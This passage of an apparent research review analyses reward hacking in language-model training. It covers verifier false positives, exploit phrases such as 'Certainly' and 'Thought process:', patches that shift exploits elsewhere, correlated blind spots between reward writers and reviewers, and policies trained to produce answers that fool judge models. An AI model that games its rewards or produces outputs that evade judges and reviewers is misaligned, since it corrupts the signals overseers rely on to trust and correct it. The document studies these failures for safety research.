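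*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training. Harmful errors lower the true reward or slow its rise, and benign errors barely affect it. Beneficial errors make it rise faster than it would if the policy were trained on a perfect reward.

Benign errors include those on improbable outputs and many that over-credit an output but still leave its reward below the policy's average. Suppose an output should get a reward of 0 but gets 0.3, while the average is 0.4. Its advantage is negative, so training usually makes it less likely, and a rising average lowers its probability further.

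A reward error is beneficial when it gives too little reward to a common, mediocre output where training would otherwise stall. The paper tests this with a small language model that had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for each could leave the policy following only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both taught it both. With other pairs of instructions, the stricter reward failed and half marks worked. The value of an error therefore depends on the starting policy, so a reviewer can't determine it from the reward code alone.

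The effect of an exploit also depends on what else changes when the policy learns it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a verifier that was correct except that it passed any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it and usually went on to calculate properly. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64% with "Certainly" and fell below 1% with "python", compared with 86% under a correct verifier.

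Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-token phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if they appeared mostly in worse-than-average outputs and to a plateau if they came from better-than-average ones. Rare phrases from worse outputs faded away because training on the correct part of the reward made them even rarer. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the right one. Accepting close answers on only one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers that passed but gave worse results, probably because every undeserved reward then pushed the policy in the same direction.

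Rejecting correct outputs did much less damage. When the verifier failed every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally.

Arunkumar and colleagues weakened the verifier in seven ways in their experiment with access rules, where they knew the exact true reward. The policy's true reward started at 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

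| Fault in the verifier | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Similar features confused | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Only the decision checked | 0.714 |
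| Credit for the decisive features, no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Credit if the cited features settle the decision, no penalty for extra ones | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifier with a missing rule scored the trained policy's explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet training against it worked about as well as training against the exact reward. The verifier still put most explanations in the right order, and GRPO-style updates depend more on that order than on the level of the scores. The last two verifiers scored explanations too high on average, and the policy learned to pad its explanations under both.

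Frequent random misreading lowered true reward about as much as padding did, but it did so by obscuring the useful signal. The policy learned no exploit because none of its behaviours reliably triggered the misreadings. To compare the two kinds of fault, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. For the same amount of misranking, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. Optimistic verifiers also did more damage in a second implementation with different software, but the estimated ratio there ranged from 1 to about 10.

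An optimistic verifier is not always exploitable. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the amount of wrong code rewarded did not grow over 800 updates. Errors like the leap-day gap may often behave this way if each task has its own small gap and no single strategy exploits them all.

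### What follows a patch

A writer who discovers an exploit can block it, but the policy still produces other outputs that the verifier over-credits. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy had not exploited that pattern first in the original runs, and blocking it did not change which pattern was exploited first. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 updates in one run and 20 in the other, after which the policy exploited a different pattern.

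Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's outputs overall, so the pattern had little advantage and its frequency stayed flat.

One exploit can also replace another without anyone patching the first. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. In one of these runs, "{" took hold after 40 updates and "Thought process:" 10 updates later. The judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. Once the policy's outputs consist mostly of one exploit, the average score in each group is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a more reliable pattern can beat that average. But the policy must still be producing the more reliable pattern. In another run, that pattern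 had already disappeared from the outputs, and the first exploit remained.

Correcting one reward error can move the problem to a quality that nobody was watching. Learned reward models tend to favour long answers, so developers commonly penalize length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice by using GRPO to train a small Llama model against such a reward model, with no penalty or with one of two per-token penalties. Each version was run four times. The stronger penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

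Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and that reward models tend to favour the confident tone that remains. The shorter answers may also have directly reduced accuracy somewhat by leaving less room to work things out. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, and neither did the model's tendency to give in when a user disagreed, so a reviewer who checked only those measures would have judged the patch successful.

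In what they call bias substitution, removing one bias from a reward shifts the policy towards another unwanted feature without improving true quality. In overcorrection, true quality falls but no other unwanted feature changes. They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of outputs, even one that uses the true reward, can always distinguish these two outcomes from a successful repair. The same repaired reward can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, because the two policies produce different alternatives to the behaviour that the repair removed.

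Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which should have blocked the exploit because "silver" breaks the rule. Instead, the patch sped up the exploit. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the model made little progress on following the rule, and the hidden bonus became the easier way to raise its reward.

### Policies that rarely find exploits

In some experiments, models barely learn the exploits that researchers planted for them to find. *Investigating reward hacking* describes one such experiment by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier, put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions, and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. Across many variations of the training method, the models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all,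 unless the prompt told them to look for some.

In one run, the gap between the exploitable verifier's score and a secure verifier's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the outputs behind that gap were exploits of the leap-day kind, ordinary attempts with bugs that the tests missed.

A lack of ability did not explain the slow learning. EleutherAI fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about a quarter of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A model may therefore almost never try an exploit in ordinary training even if it can find that exploit on request, and model families can differ widely in how often they do so.

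Similar limits appear with judges that score by a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an environment that adds known biases to such judges and records when a policy begins to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after between 68 and 478 updates and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases less closely connected with the task.

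A short experiment can't prove that a rare exploit is harmless, because low exploit rates are hard to measure. A pattern that never appeared in the 4,000 samples of Lyu and colleagues could still have earned a reward every five or six updates. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate lower rates by fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploits, starting the original model's outputs with the copy's reasoning, and correcting for how unlikely that opening was. Early in training, even this method underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude.

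### What "concentrates" can mean

These results narrow the first step of the argument. Training concentrates on over-crediting errors that the policy already triggers occasionally, provided the verifier accepts those outputs more often than the alternatives. How often the policy already triggers an error is the best available guide to which exploit comes first, while the verifier's acceptance rate matters more for which exploit replaces it. If the writer has fixed every error they noticed, the policy can exploit only errors they missed, and the experiments with rare exploits suggest it may exploit only a small share of those.

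Exposure does not depend on whether a person would recognise the exploit. Anyone who read the outputs in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues would see at once that "{" is not a solution to a mathematics problem, so these exploits were not blind spots for a human reviewer.

But if the reviewer is the same model as the judge and has the same instructions, it has the same false-positive rate that helped select the exploit. The patterns that took over later tended to be ones the judge accepted even more reliably.

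## Why a writer who missed an error tends to miss it again on review

Step 3 of the argument is that a reviewer who resembles the writer overlooks the errors the writer overlooked. This can happen without stubbornness or pride in one's own work. The writer's first check removes the errors that are easy to notice, so the errors left for a second check of the same kind are harder to notice than average.

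### A model from fault-tolerant software

Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs hides mistakes made by only one. The benefit depends on how rarely the programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee gave a reason to expect joint failures even from teams that never communicate in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the next program is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard.

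Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to the search for faults in one program, which is close to the situation of a reward under review. Let $\theta(i)$ be the probability that the writer misses error $i$ while drafting and checking the reward, and $\phi(i)$ the probability that the reviewer misses it later. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the errors a draft might contain, with likelier errors counting for more. For any one error, the model treats the two misses as independent, so the chance that both happen is $\theta(i)\phi(i)$. The share of surviving errors that the reviewer also misses is then

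$$P(\text{missed at review} \mid \text{missed at writing}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta\phi]}{\mathbb{E}[\theta]} = \mathbb{E}[\phi] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\phi)}{\mathbb{E}[\theta]}$$

The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for the writer to catch also tend to be hard for the reviewer to catch. In that case, the reviewer misses a larger share of the errors the writer missed than of errors in general, as the weak conclusion requires.

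If the reviewer is the writer again, or someone with the same strengths and weaknesses, $\phi$ equals $\theta$ and the covariance becomes the variance of $\theta$. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard to notice. Littlewood and colleagues were certain that this is never true of a real fault-finding procedure. It was not true of the tests that Shi and colleagues examined, which covered unusual inputs unevenly and scored only 0.10 out of 1 for checking the code that handles exceptions (errors raised while a program runs). Tests for very simple functions had the same gaps, to a lesser degree.

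### A draft with 100 errors

Suppose a draft reward contains 100 errors. The writer misses each of 90 easy errors 5% of the time and each of 10 hard ones 90% of the time. On average, 13.5 errors survive the writer's own check, 4.5 easy and 9 hard. The table shows what happens when reviewers with the same miss rates then check the reward one after another, and someone fixes each error they notice.

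| Stage | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Share missed at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 90 | 10 | |
| Writer's own check | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5% |
| One review | 0.2 | 8.1 | 62% |
| Another review | 0.01 | 7.3 | 88% |

Every reviewer in this table is at least as careful as the writer. The miss rate rises from 13.5% to 62% and then to 88% only because hard errors make up a growing share of the errors that remain. For the same reason, a review that finds very few errors is weak evidence that few remain.

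A reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the writer's can catch more of the surviving errors than a better reviewer who shares the writer's weaknesses. The unrelated reviewer would miss 13.5% of the survivors, leaving about 1.8 errors. Suppose the other reviewer is half as likely as the writer to miss any given error, missing easy ones 2.5% of the time and hard ones 45%. That reviewer would miss 31% of the survivors, despite catching more errors than the unrelated reviewer on the original draft.

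The covariance can also be negative. A reviewer who misses 14.4% of the easy errors and 5% of the hard ones again misses 13.5% of all the errors in the draft, but only 8% of the surviving errors. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that something like this explains why testers prefer mixing several methods to applying one at length.

These figures describe all surviving errors, but a policy exploits only some of them. Littlewood and colleagues address a similar problem by weighting each fault by how often the program's inputs trigger it. Here the weight is the chance that training exploits the error. If training is three times as likely to exploit each surviving easy error as each hard one, the reviewer misses 39% of the exploits instead of 62%. The share the reviewer misses falls below the original 13.5% only if training is more than 18 times as likely to exploit the easy ones. So the weak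 conclusion could fail, but only if training is far less likely to exploit errors that are hard to see.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a program from the same specification, producing 27 versions. Each version was extremely reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the number of inputs on which multiple versions failed was well over what independence would predict. They also concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce the faults that caused these joint failures.

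Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues repeated the exercise with language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

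If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests should share 0.8 failures. In fact, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess comes from the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, which requires no further similarity between the programs.

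Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. They compared the gain in reliability from voting with the gain that independent failures would have given.

| How the voting programs were chosen | Share of the possible gain, 3 programs | Share of the possible gain, 5 programs |
|---|---|---|
| All programs pooled | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
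| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The largest loss came from using one model throughout. Changing the prompt, the easiest way to get a "second opinion", made hardly any difference. This fits Brilliant and colleagues' conclusion about working environments.

Counting shared test failures may understate how alike the mistakes are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of test failures, yet most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's contents were arranged.

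These experiments measure how programs fail, not how reviewers overlook errors. They are relevant to review because a reviewer who works out the expected answer with the same faulty method will accept the faulty result. The writer who believes that 1900 was a leap year is an example.

### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) ran an experiment closer to review in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to Python tasks, and kept faulty solutions that still passed at least half of the reference tests. For each task, they chose the fault that the fewest reference tests exposed. The model that had written the faulty code then wrote tests for the task. A fault counted as detected if some test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

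Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone, in a new session, caught about 25% of the faults. Tests it wrote in the same conversation, after its own faulty code, caught about 14%. All five models did worse when they wrote the tests in the same conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

The effect did not depend on the models remembering that they had written the code. Adding the faulty code to the task description in a new session lowered detection by 13 points on average. When the code was included, removing the task description made no significant difference, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the code to judge what the program should do. The models wrote better tests even from a deliberately vague task description than from the code.

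Asking the models to do more work did not fix this. Konstantinou and colleagues had them reason step by step, summarise the code first, or check their finished tests with a series of questions. When the models could see the code, each of these methods caught fewer faults than prompting with the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from descriptions alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults.

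The tests often ran the faulty part of the code. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour least but detected it most. Konstantinou and colleagues infer that the difference probably lies in the expected results. In the leap-day example, a test might cover 28 February to 1 March 2024 but give the expected number of days as 1 because that is what the function returns.

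The coincident-failure model leaves this effect out because it assumes that, for any one error, the earlier miss has no influence on the later one. In the model, misses are correlated only because some errors are harder to see than others. Here, what the writer produced after the first miss affects the later judgment, so the reviewer's miss rate can be higher than the model implies. Getting the tests or the expected results from someone who has not yet seen the solution remedies this with little effort.

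The models caught only 25% of their own faults even without seeing the code, but this result is harder to interpret because the experiment used faults chosen for being hard to expose. Only a comparison with tests from other models could show how much of the failure is specific to the model that made the mistake.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

A developer might give the review to a different model, which helps more if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors,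 as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used individual models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted their wrong answers when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers on questions it got wrong. Accepting a shared mistake is a blind spot in the sense used here, since the judge can't find the mistake by rereading the answer.

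Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

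Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from other models, with no answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

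Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least related failures of any pair, and they achieved 59% of the possible gain from voting with three programs and 69% with five. Much of the similarity among weak models came from simple faults that strong models avoid. For one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models produced none.

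The two findings need not conflict, because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong and ask whether the wrong answers match. As models improve, more of the questions they still get wrong may have one very tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could add to the effect, because two strong models that both give the correct answer would then count as making the same error. A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. In older research on N-version software, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related possibility, that debugging can make separate versions more reliable but less diverse.

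Writing a reward is more like programming than answering multiple-choice questions, so the results on programs may be the better guide. But Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of 2026, and the other two papers are from 2025, so the direction of the trend among current models is uncertain.

The disagreement matters less for a model that reviews its own reward, because even the strongest models in the programming experiment repeated their own failures. On edge cases, the failures of GPT-OSS's programs matched each other more closely than they matched those of other models, and this gap was larger than for any other model.

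### Exploits that are obvious on sight

This evidence may seem to overlook that a reviewer has an actual output to look at. People can recognise many exploits without expertise. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as the reward. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same reappearing targets, and it never finished the race. Whoever chose the score as the reward had not foreseen this, but anyone who watched the boat for a minute would see that it was racing badly.

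In the model, such an error has a high $\theta$ and a $\phi$ close to zero. If most errors are like this, the covariance is zero or negative, and even the weak conclusion fails.

Training also makes an exploit easier to find. An output that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of ten. If training raises its share to half of all outputs, that chance rises to 99.9%. A reviewer who reads only a handful of outputs will therefore almost certainly see an exploit this common, but may miss a rarer one.

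A recent case from Meta shows the whole sequence. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI agents that carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as finding out which city most of the user's friends live in. A verifier takes each action that changes something and compares it with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's identifier and uses a judge model to decide whether free text, such as a message, is equivalent to the reference. On 450 runs labelled by people, the verifier's verdicts matched the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a judge model alone.

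When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. The agent filled that message with increasingly complicated strings of code, and the judge accepted them. In one example, the agent said it was giving the contact with the most calendar events, but put template code for finding the contact in place of the name. The team noticed and added a check on message style that was the same for every task, which stopped the exploit in later runs.

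The team did not foresee the error, and the judge also missed it, at least under its original instructions, which were to decide whether two messages were equivalent. The added style check also relies on a judge model, so models could apparently reject such messages when asked about style. A reviewer who seems unable to see an error may sometimes miss it because of the question they were asked.

### Repairs guided by training results

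Wang and colleagues also let Claude Haiku 4.5 revise the code for its puzzle rewards up to three times. An agent trained on each reward for 500 short episodes, and the model then received the results and automatic warnings about likely faults. In one puzzle, an early reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles and finished only about 5% of the time. High reward with a low success rate triggers one of the warnings.

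| Feedback to the model | Success, DoorKey-8×8 | Success, KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

In both puzzles the agent has to find a key and open a door. The last row supports the objection, because a model repaired its own unnoticed errors. But learning that the results were poor helped only a little in one puzzle and not at all in the other. Most of the improvement came when the model was given a list of faults common in such rewards. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the specific warnings may have added little.

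Much of the benefit may not depend on seeing results. In a further test with three models, Wang and colleagues provided the same list of faults and a full description of the environment for the first draft. The advantage of revising then varied with the model and the puzzle, and none of the six comparisons was statistically reliable after correction for multiple testing.

The success rate in this experiment came from the puzzle itself, so it was correct no matter how bad the reward was. A writer who has to judge success by the same standards that went into the reward has no such independent measure. The second writer in the leap-day example would see a high training reward and a function that gives the answers they expect, so they would find nothing to repair.

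A more direct test of step 3 would have a model review two sets of exploits matched for difficulty, one of rewards it wrote and one of rewards others wrote, and compare how many it accepts from each set. The difference would measure how much a writer's failure to see an error when writing a reward carries over to review.

### Which errors survive repeated review

Review works less often than known exploits suggest, because an exploit appears in a paper only if somebody recognised it. If a policy exploits a reward error that everyone involved misses, they record the run as a success. The boat and the code-filled messages show that obvious exploits are common, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all exploits is obvious.

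In the 100-error example, suppose that eight of the ten hard errors are hard only to foresee. When the reviewer is shown an exploit of one of these eight, they miss the error 5% of the time, as with the easy errors. The other two are blind spots, which the reviewer misses 90% of the time. Suppose also that training eventually exploits every error that survives.

The 13.5 errors that survive the writer's check now include about 1.8 blind spots. The reviewer misses 16% of the exploits on first review, compared with 62% in the earlier example. The objection is therefore right about most of what training finds, and the strong conclusion is false. The weak conclusion still holds even with two blind spots among the 100 original errors, because the same reviewer would miss only 7% of exploits of all 100.

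If someone fixes the errors the first review caught and restarts training, the next review misses 67% of the remaining errors, and the one after that misses 88%, because each round removes nearly all the unforeseen errors but hardly any blind spots. This calculation holds the reviewer's miss rates fixed, although training can also make wrong outputs harder to reject.

All three steps of the argument hold for blind spots. For unforeseen errors, steps 1 and 2 hold, but step 3 fails if someone looks at the exploit and asks the right question about it. The strong conclusion therefore fits poorly with the first exploits a policy finds, and much better with those that remain after several rounds of review and repair by the same people or the same model.

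## How training makes wrong outputs harder for reviewers to reject

A reviewer's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, so it depends on which wrong outputs the policy produces. Suppose 90% of wrong date functions crash or return absurd results, and 10% make a subtle mistake such as ignoring leap days. A reviewer who accepts 5% of the obvious failures and 80% of the subtle ones has a false-positive rate of 12.5%. If training changes the mix so that 80% of the wrong functions make subtle mistakes, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, accepts 65% of all wrong functions.

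Let $v$ be the probability that the training verifier accepts a given wrong output, and $a$ the probability that the reviewer accepts it. Suppose a round of training makes each wrong output more or less common in proportion to $v$. The reviewer's false-positive rate on the new wrong outputs is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[va]}{\mathbb{E}[v]} = \mathbb{E}[a] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v,a)}{\mathbb{E}[v]}$$

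where the averages run over the wrong outputs from before that round. The formula has the same form as the one for errors that both writer and reviewer miss, with outputs in place of errors. If the reviewer and the verifier accept the same outputs, the rate in the example rises from 12.5% to 53% after one round and 77% after two. If their acceptances are unrelated, it stays at 12.5%. Real training can also produce new kinds of wrong output, which the formula leaves out.

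*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared verifiers for mathematical answers. Language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of outputs, but more vulnerable to reward hacking once training began.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the change using one model, Qwen3-4B, as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, and judged them without access to the correct answers. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output in a pair more likely relative to the other. A separate check compared the model's final answers with those in GSM8K, but its results were not used in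 judging or training.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% before training to 93.8% after, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Accepted answers were correct about 28% of the time before training and about 21% after, so by then the judge's approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge answers from before and after training on a sample of 128 problems. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. The rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion version. The number of wrong answers barely changed. The wrong answers that the judge accepted from after training were shorter on average than those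 from before, and they were neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic.

In a control experiment, Zhou used the exact-match check as the reward and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The inflated acceptance rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

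The main experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning allowed, the model started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy was 9 to 13 points after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. But the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a small gap does not show that the judge is good at spotting errors. In one run with reasoning allowed, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

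The result also varied between runs and models. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, its false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models to write out solutions to GSM8K problems, with rewards from separate judges that stayed fixed. After 100 to 150 updates, the judges accepted between 47% and 99% of wrong answers, depending on the pairing, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers. With the smaller policy, the final rates were 99%, 86% and 47% for Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead,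 the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even then, so its failure to improve under the judges is not evidence against them.

The largest Qwen2.5 judge accepted one answer in which the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Anyone who redid the sum would find the mistake, but this judge had to answer yes or no without writing out any working.

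### Whether the answers convince other judges

Zhou also gave the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to judges that were not used in training. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate and its discrimination, which is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The figures come from the most conservative of three runs.

| Judge | False-positive rate before | After | Discrimination before | After |
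|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the effect transferred to the other judges to different degrees. The training judge rejected 35% of wrong answers before training and 9% afterwards, a relative drop of 73%. The same rate fell by 65% for the Gemma judge, 46% for the largest Qwen judge, and only 17% for the Llama judge. More than half of the Llama judge's decline in discrimination came from rejecting more correct answers, as its acceptance rate for them fell from 75% to 65%. The Llama result therefore better supports the view that the new answers were harder to judge than the view that they were more convincing.

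After training, the other judges, Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimously accepted 255 wrong answers whose earlier versions they had not all accepted. For 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the earlier version, so the change was not limited to greater leniency towards answers that were already borderline.

Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge the answers from three of the Gemma runs, two of which led to exploitation. In those two, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In the third, it fell slightly, to 31%. DPO on its own therefore did not make answers more convincing to a second judge.

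On open-ended tasks, patterns that fool the judge used in training can also fool stronger judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against judges that reason before scoring learned patterns that could fool GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

Some exploits do not transfer to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The models had memorised particular wrong answers that their judges happened to accept.

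Behavior that applied to many questions at once did carry over to new ones. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. After one strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the policy refused to answer 98% of the questions of this kind that it had previously got right. This may explain why transfer was so much stronger in Zhou's experiment. Short, tidy working can make a wrong answer look better on any arithmetic problem, and several judges may respond to it in the same way.

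### Medical and scientific answers scored by rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier, and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. On answers from the starting policy, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

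Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by their value in the rubric, that all three panel models rejected.

| Verifier | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
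| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel rejected about two-thirds of new credits. The rejection rate rose similarly for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, were consistent with the panel's judgments. The policy trained with the weak verifier reached its best score after 200 updates and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other policy kept nearly all of its improvement.

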